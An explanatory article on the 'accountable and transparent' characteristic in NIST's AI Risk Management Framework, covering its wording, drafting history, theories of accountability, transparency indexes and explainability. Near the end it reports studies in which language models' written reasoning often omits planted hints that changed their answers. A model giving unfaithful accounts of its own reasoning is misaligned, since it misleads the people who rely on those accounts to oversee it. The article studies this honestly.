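# "Accountable and Transparent": A Trustworthiness Characteristic in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

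## The NIST framework and what it says about accountability and transparency

"Accountable and transparent" is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement science and technical standards, and it does not regulate AI companies. Companies, public bodies and anyone else who builds or uses AI may follow all, part or none of the AI RMF.

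Congress had asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST argued that it was needed because AI carries risks that ordinary software does not. An AI system may learn from data that change over time, sometimes unexpectedly. People often use it in complex settings where failures are hard to detect, and its risks also depend on who operates it and in what social context. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government.

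The framework's voluntary status matters more for this characteristic than for most, because accountability usually implies that somebody can impose a consequence. NIST sets no acceptable level of risk and no penalty for a bad result. It also concedes that using the AI RMF alone will not create the accountability mechanisms, clear roles and suitable incentives that organisations need for risk management to work.

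### Seven characteristics and four functions

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is first of all valid and reliable, meaning that it does what its intended use requires and continues to do so. It is safe, meaning that it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. It is secure against attack and resilient when conditions change. It is explainable and interpretable, so that people can understand how it works and what its output means. It is privacy-enhanced, and it is fair, with harmful bias managed. The remaining characteristic is "accountable and transparent". NIST does not expect every system to score highly on all seven. Improving one characteristic often weakens another, and some matter little in a given setting, though NIST adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

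A diagram in the framework shows the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Valid and reliable" forms the base because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box because, according to the caption, it relates to all the other characteristics. NIST adds in the accompanying text that accountability and transparency concern both the processes inside an AI system and its external setting.

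To illustrate the vertical box, suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic program and finds it accurate. There are still the questions of whether anyone outside the test team can learn the result and who is accountable if the test was careless. The same questions arise when the hospital tests the program for safety, security, privacy and fairness.

The second half of the framework moves from characteristics to activities, which NIST sorts into four core functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. In Map, the organisation establishes the context in which a system will operate and identifies its risks. In Measure, it analyses and tracks those risks, and in Manage, it decides what to do about them. NIST divides each function into categories and numbered subcategories, all worded as outcomes to reach. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for reaching them.

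The framework addresses accountability mainly in its Govern function. GOVERN 2 calls for accountability structures, and its three subcategories cover documented roles and lines of communication, training for staff and partners, and executive leaders' responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. These provisions concern accountability within the organisation. The framework offers less to people outside it, chiefly MEASURE 3.3, under which users and affected communities should have a way to report problems and appeal against a system's outcomes.

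The subcategory that deals with the characteristic by name is MEASURE 2.8, and it is mild. It calls on organisations to examine and document the risks associated with transparency and accountability. Under MEASURE 2.5, by contrast, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable, and under MEASURE 2.6 that it is safe. An organisation could satisfy MEASURE 2.8 by writing down that its system is opaque and that nobody in particular answers for it. (Privacy gets the same gentle wording.)

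### Section 3.4, sentence by sentence

Section 3.4 of the framework, about a page long, covers the characteristic. It begins, "Trustworthy AI depends upon accountability. Accountability presupposes transparency." NIST offers little argument for either claim before turning to transparency, which takes up most of the rest of the section.

NIST defines transparency as how much information people who interact with an AI system can obtain about the system and its outputs, even if they do not know they are dealing with AI. Transparency is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on what information people can get, whether or not they understand it. For example, a job applicant who does not know that a program ranks her CV has no reason to ask about it, so an organisation that only answers questions would never tell her about the program.

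Read strictly, the definition of transparency still leaves some people out. In an appendix, NIST describes "affected individuals/communities" as everyone whom an AI system or its decisions affect, directly or indirectly, and notes that they do not necessarily interact with the system. Someone whose street gets fewer ambulances because a program sent them elsewhere has not interacted with the program, so under this reading that person has no claim to information. NIST may not have intended this, since it counts affected communities among its "AI actors", the people and organisations with a part in an AI system's life, and the next sentence of section 3.4 mentions AI actors as well as users.

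In the next sentence, NIST describes "meaningful transparency" as access to appropriate levels of information, which depend on the stage of the system's life and on the role or knowledge of the person receiving it. An engineer who must connect a model to a hospital's records needs its technical documentation, while a patient probably needs to know that a program was involved and whom to ask about it. More disclosure therefore does not always mean more transparency. Somebody must still decide what is appropriate for whom, and because the framework is voluntary, that will usually be the organisation disclosing the information.

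NIST claims that transparency increases confidence in an AI system by promoting understanding. It cites no evidence for this claim about how people react, and the claim cannot hold in general, because accurate information about a bad system ought to reduce confidence in it. NIST comes close to admitting this a few lines later, when it warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure, fair or protective of privacy. There it gives a better reason for wanting transparency, which is that it is difficult to establish whether an opaque system has those qualities, and harder still to keep checking as the system evolves.

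The characteristic has a wide scope. It covers design decisions, training data, model training, the structure of the model and its intended uses, as well as how and when decisions at deployment, after deployment and by end users "were made and by whom". The words "by whom" matter because an organisation could publish all its training data and the structure of its model without naming a single person. Anyone seeking to hold somebody responsible would first look for facts about people, such as who approved the deployment.

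NIST devotes one sentence to redress, meaning the correction of a wrong output or compensation for the harm it did. It says transparency is "often necessary" for redress when outputs are incorrect or otherwise lead to negative impacts. This wording allows that a person may sometimes obtain redress without learning much about the system, and that information may not be enough to obtain it. NIST adds that developers should consider how an operator or user will learn that the system has caused, or may be about to cause, an adverse outcome.

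Section 3.4 does not return to accountability until its third paragraph. There, NIST says that anyone seeking accountability for the outcomes of AI systems should consider the role of the AI actors involved, and that the relationship between risk and accountability differs between cultures, legal systems, sectors and societies. Where consequences are severe, "such as when life and liberty are at stake", developers and deployers should consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices "proportionally and proactively". This must mean that they should do more when more is at stake. But NIST only asks them to consider doing so, and it does not say how a proportionate practice would differ between, for example, a program that advises on bail and one that recommends films.

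NIST adds that organisational practices and governing structures for reducing harm, such as risk management, can help lead to "more accountable systems". The phrase is odd because a system cannot be dismissed, sued or embarrassed, and so cannot be accountable in any ordinary sense. Elsewhere, the framework clearly places responsibility on people, as in the subcategory on executive leaders. The heading "accountable and transparent" has the same problem, since it describes a machine as accountable when the word properly applies to the people behind it.

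NIST adds that measures for transparency and accountability should take account of their effect on the organisation that carries them out, including the resources they require and the need to protect proprietary information. Both concerns are reasonable, and a small company cannot document its systems as a large bank can. But section 3.4 contains no test for when a trade secret should be disclosed, for instance to a person who needs the information to challenge a decision. The closest guidance comes earlier in the same chapter, where NIST writes that organisations should resolve tradeoffs between characteristics in a way that is transparent and "appropriately justifiable".

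NIST says that recording where training data came from, and being able to trace a system's decisions back to subsets of that data, can help with both transparency and accountability. It notes that training data may be under copyright and that developers should follow the applicable intellectual property laws. It also encourages developers to test different kinds of transparency tools with the organisations that deploy their systems, so that people use the systems as intended.

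Section 3.4 does not define accountability. Accountability usually means being answerable for conduct or outcomes to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. The section includes the AI actors who might answer and the outcomes they might answer for, but it does not identify anyone to whom they answer or mention consequences.

Section 3.4, on accountability and transparency, is the only one of the seven sections on trustworthiness characteristics that cites no sources. In sections 3.1 to 3.3, NIST quotes definitions of validation, reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and adapts ISO's definition of resilience. For explainability, privacy and bias, it refers readers to other NIST publications.

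### How two principles became one characteristic

NIST had come closer to a definition in October 2021, when it circulated a discussion draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk*. The draft sorted the sources of AI risk into three groups: technical attributes that engineers can measure, matters of human perception and judgement, and guiding principles. It was inconsistent about where transparency belonged. Its opening summary put transparency in the second group, describing it as whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance. The summary put accountability among the guiding principles, which NIST said "cannot be measured consistently across domains because of their dependence on context". A few pages later, the detailed discussion and a table listed both transparency and accountability as guiding principles, alongside fairness.

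The 2021 draft was blunter about accountability than anything in the final text. NIST tied accountability to risk and "blame", explaining that the question is who the responsible party is if a risky outcome occurs. It cited the anthropologist Mary Douglas on how perceptions of risk and blame differ between cultures. Section 3.4 of the final framework keeps the remark about cultural differences but drops the word "blame" and the reference to a responsible party, which was the closest NIST had come to defining accountability.

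The 2021 draft's treatment of transparency was closer to the final version. It described transparency as the extent to which information is available, but to "a decision-maker" judging the system rather than to individuals interacting with it, as in the final version. It also listed what to be open about, including how decisions were made, when, and "by whom". The draft already contained the assumption behind the doubtful sentence on confidence, that people perceive risk because they lack information and that transparency fills the gap.

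In the draft, NIST also gave an early account of how the two ideas relate, observing that transparency is often framed as a means to some broader value, "such as accountability". Section 3.4 opens with the stronger claim that accountability presupposes transparency, which makes transparency a requirement, whereas a means can be one of several. The policy documents that NIST was trying to reconcile at the time, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the European Union and the US government, each listed transparency and accountability as separate items.

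NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021) sketched the four functions but had no list of characteristics. The first full draft of the framework, in March 2022, again listed accountability and transparency as guiding principles. In the second draft, in August 2022, NIST made them a single characteristic, and the January 2023 version kept that pairing. In 2021 NIST had said that nobody could measure accountability consistently, but by 2023 accountability had a numbered subcategory under Measure. This history may help explain why the subcategory is so undemanding.

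### Revision and current status

NIST calls the AI RMF a living document and planned from the start to hold a formal review no later than 2028, but revision has already begun. At the top of *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the web copy of the chapter containing section 3.4, NIST states that a revised version is in progress. In a longer notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST explains that the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

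Those instructions clearly apply to parts of the framework, such as the category GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity. They do not apply to section 3.4, which mentions none of the three subjects, although NIST could still rewrite it for its own reasons. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a revised text, so the January 2023 wording remains current.

NIST continues to build on that wording. In April 2026 it announced a profile, an adaptation of the framework to a particular setting, for critical infrastructure such as power and water. The concept note for this profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), states that the profile will address the trustworthiness characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF", but the AI RMF does not define accountability. Like section 3.4, the note emphasizes transparency in its examples,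 and it never uses the word "accountability". The examples include systems that degrade "gracefully and transparently" while alerting human supervisors, transparent tools for monitoring compliance, and diagnostic assistants whose recommendations an auditor could trace.

The White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the statutory definition of AI has not changed and that agencies need not rewrite existing documents. The AI RMF can therefore keep its name.

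## Whether accountability depends on transparency

Section 3.4 says that "accountability presupposes transparency" but does not define accountability, so testing the claim requires a definition from elsewhere. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of it. The paper also describes a "minimal consensus" among academics that accountability means answering, after the event, to someone with a legitimate claim on one's work.

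### An actor, a forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability more exactly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens wanted a way to establish whether European Union bodies were accountable. A benefits agency that wrongly stops a family's payments is accountable in this sense if, for example, a parliamentary committee can summon its director, reject the explanation and press for the director's removal.

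Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some would limit it to reporting and debate. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without being able to punish anyone. He also allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, so the AI RMF's voluntary status does not rule out accountability under it. But the actor must feel obliged to explain itself to a particular forum, and a statement to the general public does not meet that requirement.

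Section 3.4 covers only the actor and the conduct in this scheme. NIST comes a little closer in the *Measure* part of its Playbook, which suggests metrics for whether designers, developers and deployers keep clear lines of responsibility and "are open to inquiries". Being open to inquiries is roughly what Bovens means by letting the forum ask questions, although NIST does not say whose inquiries it means.

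Other writers have supplied the definition that NIST left out. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, adapts the AI RMF to Canadian law and gives a "NIST definition" of "accountable and transparent" that begins "clear assignment of responsibility for AI system actions" and then covers openness about how the system works and what its limits are. Etemad puts the same label on paraphrases of other characteristics, so he probably meant a loose summary, but a reader could easily quote it as NIST's own. The wording is also weaker than Bovens's, because an organisation can assign responsibility to an official whom nobody ever questions. Etemad's requirements for Canadian organisations are stronger than this definition, ranging from a complaints process for low-impact systems to compulsory human review, with power to overturn the decision, for high-impact ones.

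### Three premises

The likeliest argument that accountability presupposes transparency has three premises:

1. To hold someone answerable, a forum has to judge their conduct.
2. To judge their conduct, it needs information about that conduct.
3. That information is what NIST calls transparency.

If all three premises are true, there can be no accountability without transparency. Bovens accepts a similar view of government, calling freedom of information a very important prerequisite for accountability because it may give forums the information they need. But each premise has a counterexample, and some counterexamples weaken the argument more than others.

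Strict liability is a problem for the idea that a forum must judge conduct. It makes someone pay for a harm even if they took every care, as with the keeper of a tiger that mauls a visitor. If a statute made the benefits agency compensate everyone whose payments its program wrongly stopped, no court would need to know who approved the program or how carefully they had tested it. Whether this is accountability depends on the definition. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell, whose scheme Cranefield and Oren summarise, counts liability as one of five dimensions of accountability, and on that view the objection succeeds. On Bovens's view it fails, because the agency pays without explaining anything. Strict liability reduces the amount of information that accountability needs, but the family must still find out that the decision was wrong and which body to pursue before it can claim. If it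 has to show that a program made the decision, it must know that too.

Cryptography casts doubt on the second premise. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing a decision-making program in full can be undesirable, for instance when it would expose private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit. The abstract of a talk with the same title describes an alternative that uses a "zero-knowledge commit-and-prove protocol". In outline, an agency first publishes a commitment *c* to its decision rule *f*. Nobody can read *f* from *c*, and the agency cannot later substitute another rule. When the agency decides the case of a person with data *x*, it issues the decision *y* with a mathematical proof that *y* = *f*(*x*) for the rule it committed to. An outsider can check the proof without learning the rule.

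Other researchers have applied the technique to harder cases. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* concerns court orders for surveillance, which must stay secret so that the suspect does not find out. It proposes a system in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done, prove that their actions were consistent, and jointly compute statistics for the public. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a design that allows public audits even where the rules themselves are secret, and prevents officials from back-dating a record.

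These systems show that a forum can check some things without seeing the code, the rule or the data. They do not refute the premise, because a proof that an agency followed its rule is itself information about the agency's conduct. In other cases, even full access is not enough. A post on an LSE blog describes a program whose choice of winner reviewers could not confirm even with the full code, because they could not recreate its internal state at the time of the decision. Much of what NIST lists under transparency, such as the structure of the model, may therefore be unnecessary for some checks and insufficient for others.

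The proof cannot establish that the rule was a good one, since an agency could prove that it had applied the same unjust rule to everybody. In reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code, so constraints that engineers set in advance cannot guarantee its absence. Somebody with authority over the agency still has to read the rule and consider how it affects people.

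The third premise is the weakest, because a regulator may have confidential access to records that nobody else can see. In Quebec, according to Etemad, organisations keep records of their AI systems that the privacy commissioner can review. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires little public disclosure from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The code of practice under the Act only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. A regulator with confidential access could question and penalise a company without its customers knowing. That access would not count as transparency under NIST's definition, which concerns the information available to people who interact with the system, because a regulator reading records does not interact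 with it.

NIST could reply that a regulator's file fits its own account of meaningful transparency, which tailors information to the recipient's role. Needs do differ by role, and researchers have begun to study how. In one scenario in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), the respondent is on a product team choosing a model and ranks items such as citations, stated limits and information about training data. In another, the respondent is a policymaker preparing a briefing.

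But if transparency only means that whoever is judging has the information they need, NIST's sentence is almost true by definition. It would no longer give anyone a reason to publish a document or to tell a benefits claimant that a program had handled her case. Those steps would need a separate argument, for instance that a claimant cannot appeal a decision she does not know about.

Transparency often does not come before accountability, although "presupposes" also suggests that it does. Bovens treats informing the forum as the first stage of accountability itself. Cranefield and Oren report that the political scientist Jonathan Fox reviewed the evidence on public institutions and concluded that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. Fox separates access to existing information from the power to demand explanations and the power to impose sanctions or compensation.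 The power to demand explanations brings out new information, and Fox regards it as a soft form of accountability. The hard form also needs sanctions or compensation. A committee that can summon an agency's director may learn why she ignored a warning, which no disclosure policy would have revealed. NIST is right that a forum needs information, but the forum's own questions may produce it.

### Disclosure that nobody has to answer for

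Transparency without accountability is common. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe ten limitations of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If nobody can act on what is revealed, the people it exposes can carry on as before.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, scores AI companies' disclosure on 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the third edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found a mean of 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The mean in 2024 was 58, but the scores are hard to compare because 55 of the indicators were new and only 9 were unchanged. Some of the decline reflected reduced disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training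 data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

Disclosure after release is not much better. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine model providers on what they reveal once a model is in use. The mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8.

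A high score on the index does not mean that a company is accountable. The three indicators under "Accountability" cover whether a body reviews important issues before a model's release, whether the company has a policy protecting whistleblowers, and what commitments it has made to governments. Wan and colleagues describe these as measures of transparency about accountability mechanisms. A company whose review board has approved every model would earn the same point as one whose board had stopped a release. The researchers also replaced the indicators on justification and appeals under acceptable-use policies with indicators on how often companies enforce those policies and how the policies vary by region. So the current index offers less evidence on whether a user can contest a company's decision.

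The results also suggest that the prospect of accountability can make companies less open. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at the time. Wan and colleagues think that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits, and that copyright litigation discourages openness about training data. Every company published its terms of use, which set out how liability passes between developers, deployers and users and can help a developer defend itself in court. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the threat of consequences can reduce transparency unless somebody also has the power to demand the information.

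### What MEASURE 2.8 would record

The Playbook's suggestions for MEASURE 2.8 are much more demanding than the subcategory's mild wording. NIST describes transparency there as narrowing the information gap between those who build or run a system and "impacted communities", whom a strict reading of section 3.4 leaves out. It also treats people's ability to seek redress as one of the controls an organisation should have.

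Most of NIST's suggestions concern records. An organisation should keep audit logs for tracing possible sources of error or bias. It should also record how often staff override the system, how many complaints arrive, how long it takes to respond and what happens in adjudication. NIST also suggests documenting exceptions to policy and each "go" or "no/go" decision by an accountable party, and auditing whether roles such as a chief model risk officer or an oversight committee are effective. If the organisation let outsiders read these records, they could see some of how accountability works in practice.

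In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a program to make 10,000 decisions in a year. Staff override 400 of them, an override rate of 4%. Claimants file 250 complaints, a complaint rate of 2.5%, all about decisions that staff had not overridden. The agency reverses 50 of those decisions, so one complaint in five succeeds.

The figures show that staff sometimes override the program and that some complaints succeed. If the staff and the reviewers were right each time, the program made at least 450 mistakes. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether the program is usually correct or tired caseworkers approve nearly everything. The number of complaints depends on how many claimants know they can complain, so a fall in complaints could mean that fewer of them know.

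Nobody has reviewed the other 9,350 decisions. If they were wrong as often as the ones people complained about, there would be 1,870 more mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since people with good grounds are more likely to complain, but the agency's statistics don't show how much lower. Reviewers could estimate it by checking a random sample. If they checked 200 of the 9,350 and found 4 wrong, the best estimate would be 2%, or about 187 wrong decisions.

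The statistics also don't establish who must respond to the results. With a 20% success rate, the supplier might have to repair the program, the director to suspend it or the caseworkers to read files more carefully, or nobody might have to do anything. NIST doesn't suggest a rate at which somebody must act. The record of go and no-go decisions is more helpful because it could show that a particular deputy director approved the program in March despite a critical test report. The agency's critics would then know whom to question. Whether she has to reply depends on whether somebody, such as an ombudsman or a legislature, has the authority to demand an answer.

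### Whether transparency increases confidence

NIST claims that transparency increases confidence by promoting understanding. It is more cautious in the Playbook, where a lack of transparency "could lead to" less trust. In a 2026 draft on documentation, NIST treats trust as something that can rise or fall.

Experiments on disclosing AI use give reason to doubt the stronger claim. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts and others who did or did not disclose that they had used AI in their work. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. They had even less trust in people whose AI use was revealed by someone else.

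These experiments measured trust in a person who uses AI, whereas NIST was writing about confidence in the system. Also, a bare statement that someone used AI does little to promote understanding. The experiments therefore count against the general idea that openness earns trust, but they do not refute NIST's narrower claim. Accountability may also build trust indirectly. Research summarised by Cranefield and Oren suggests that it provides control, which improves an organisation's performance, and that better performance then raises trust. If so, the invented agency would earn confidence by correcting its mistakes, though publishing its 20% reversal rate might well lower confidence at first.

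### AI agents that give accounts

Under the AI RMF, people and organisations answer for AI. Some researchers now ask whether AI agents, programs that pursue goals with some independence, could take part as well. Cranefield and Oren want agents that can give an account of what they did, demand one from other agents and change their behaviour afterwards. Such an agent would prepare for later questions, for example by choosing a plan that includes logging, so here too accountability would produce transparency.

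The example is a fictional earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, then meets an obstacle that is not on its map. It arrives hours late, and wounded people get worse. The human operator asks why it did not request a new mapping flight. The robot answers that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. Some days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor discovers that the operator never consulted a technician.

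The robot does much of what Bovens requires of an actor, since it explains its conduct to a forum that can question it. Consequences are harder to apply to a machine. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it might face sanctions, but this is true only if its designers made it take sanctions into account. In the story the robots receive new rules, which is closer to repair than to punishment. The operator would also need logs to check whether the robot's explanation was true.

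This approach can overlook the role of the people who built or donated a drone, as another episode shows. One drone's battery check ignores the cold, probably because it came from a country with a warm climate, and the drone falls out of the sky. The operator sends every drone a corrected check, but nobody asks the builders or donors why they had not tested the drone in low temperatures, although section 3.4 would have directed attention to their role.

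## How transparency differs from explainability and interpretability

The supply robot in the earthquake story could tell its operator why it was late. NIST places that ability under another of its seven characteristics, "explainable and interpretable" (AI RMF, section 3.5). NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of what the system was designed to do. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

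The questions are less exact than the definitions because "why" can ask for different things in ordinary English. Someone who asks "why was I refused?" may want to know what happened inside the program, or what the refusal implies about her and whether it was reasonable.

### Two earlier reports and a clash of vocabulary

Section 3.5 refers readers to two NIST reports from 2021. The distinction between explainability and interpretability comes from one of them, NISTIR 8367, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), which draws on experiments about how people handle numbers and text. People remember information both in exact detail and as a rough "gist", and they prefer to base decisions on the gist. In Broniatowski's usage, an explanation describes the process that produced an output, while an interpretation tells a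 person what the output means for a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312; Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should be able to understand the explanation, and that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. It also proposes that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a program that printed invented reasons would meet it. The accuracy of an explanation is a separate requirement and differs from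 the accuracy of the decision, since a lender's program could be correct to refuse an applicant but give a reason that played no part in the refusal.

In section 3.5, NIST asks for a representation of the mechanisms but does not require it to be accurate. Broniatowski's earlier definition included the word "accurately."

NIST's terms may seem reversed to readers who know machine learning. Researchers in that field usually call the study of a model's internal mechanisms "interpretability" or "mechanistic interpretability", which is closer to what NIST means by explainability. Broniatowski noted in 2021 that computer scientists often use the two words interchangeably and tend to prefer "interpretable". Even Phillips and colleagues call simple models "self-interpretable" because the model itself is the explanation.

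Writers still use the terms inconsistently. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), a paper on credit risk, describes "explainable AI" methods that lenders use to counter opacity, then proposes language models as a way to close an "interpretability gap". In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) say the two properties are "often conflated" and set out to measure each separately. A hospital that orders an "interpretable" model should therefore specify whether its engineers need to inspect how the model works or its doctors need to know what a result means for a patient.

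### Which characteristic transparency belongs with

NIST pairs transparency with accountability in its list of characteristics, but compares transparency with explainability and interpretability in section 3.5. Both groupings have some merit. The pairing with accountability suits facts about people, such as who approved a deployment, which nobody could learn by studying the model.

However, all three concepts concern information about a system, and a person who wants one kind generally wants the others too. Some frameworks merge them. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), designed for clinical research and other regulated fields, includes documenting how developers made a model explainable as part of transparency.

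Pairing transparency with accountability seems better than pairing it with explainability and interpretability, because it keeps facts about people from being overlooked in favour of facts about the model. However, an organisation that assigns "Accountable and Transparent" and "Explainable and Interpretable" to different teams could publish many documents about a model and leave someone else to explain it.

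### A refused loan

In an invented example, a lender's program gives each applicant a score and refuses anyone below 640. It starts from a baseline of 660 and adjusts for three factors. One applicant loses 45 points for her debts and 10 for a short credit history, and gains 15 for her payment record:

660 − 45 − 10 + 15 = 620

What happened is that a program used her debts, credit history and payment record to give her a score of 620, below the threshold of 640, and the lender refused the loan. How it happened is the sum that produced the score. Why it happened, in NIST's sense, is that the lender uses the score to judge whether people will repay, and the lender considers her existing debts too heavy for another loan.

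To contest the refusal, she needs some of each. She needs to know that a program made the decision and which figures it used, because the figures may be wrong. If the lender had counted a loan she had already repaid, and her true debts took only 20 points off her score, her corrected score would be 645 and she would qualify. She also needs to know which factor mattered most. Removing the penalty for a short history would raise her score only to 630, so a letter that mentioned only that penalty would be truthful but of little use to her. She also needs the name of someone who can change the decision, which is not part of the score calculation.

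US credit law already requires part of this. Under the rule Broniatowski quotes, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". These reasons fall between NIST's "how" and "why" because they come from the mechanism, but the applicant must be able to use them.

The sum is a complete account only because this model is additive, meaning that each factor's effect does not depend on the others. Many models are not additive. Suppose the lender used a "both" model, which deducts 55 points only from applicants who have both heavy debts and a short history. The applicant would again score 620, since 660 − 55 + 15 = 620. SHAP, a popular explanation method based on game theory, divides the result among the factors. With an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, it would assign −27.5 points each to debt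 and history.

If the lender instead used an "either" model, which deducts the same 55 points from anyone with at least one of the two problems, SHAP would produce the same list. Yet paying off her debts would raise the applicant's score to 675 under the "both" model and leave it at 620 under the "either" model. The contributions add up to the right score in both cases, but they describe exactly how the model works only when it is additive.

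### Hard cases

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and inspect every step of the calculation, though perhaps nobody can say what the steps mean. Such a model is fairly transparent but barely explainable. Even if the weights are the mechanism, publishing them does not explain how the model works in NIST's sense, because NIST wants descriptions fitted to the user's role, knowledge and skill, and nobody can follow billions of numbers. The transparency is also partial, since a developer can release weights without revealing the training data.

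The opposite case is a simple scoring rule that the lender keeps secret. Any employee who has the rule could explain a refusal, but the applicant learns nothing, which leaves her no better off than if nobody understood the model. The lender could fix this quickly without publishing the rule. Phillips and colleagues discuss counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "with $5,000 less debt you would have qualified". These can protect trade secrets, although somebody who collects enough of them may be able to work out the rule.

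Both cases support NIST's decision to keep the terms apart. A fluent explanation that misstates how an output arose causes more trouble, because it appears to answer "how" and "why" but answers neither. This is a practical problem with language models, because many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reader may assume that this text records what produced the answer.

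In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. He gave 12 models with published weights 498 multiple-choice questions and planted six kinds of hint, including answers that the user seemed to favour and clues in metadata. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In those cases, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier research had found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which Young also tested, and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he did not. A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

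These percentages are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and planted hints are an artificial test. Still, by any of these measures, some models often left out something that had changed their answer.

Other tests are more encouraging, at least for large models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own prediction would change. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Young, by contrast, found that training method and model family mattered more than size. The two results need not conflict, because predicting one's own behaviour and admitting an influence are different tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that improving one measure of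 faithfulness may not improve another.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested models' stated reasons for rejecting an option. If the reason was that the profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one group of three small models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. A second group of three showed no clear effect.

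### MEASURE 2.9 and testing for fidelity

MEASURE 2.9, the subcategory for explainability and interpretability, says that an organisation should explain, validate and document its model and interpret the output in context. This is firmer than the instruction in MEASURE 2.8 to examine and document risks. In the Playbook, NIST also restores the accuracy requirement missing from section 3.5. NIST warns there that explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems" and advises organisations to test them for fidelity, consistency, robustness and interpretability. Fidelity is roughly what Phillips and colleagues call explanation accuracy.

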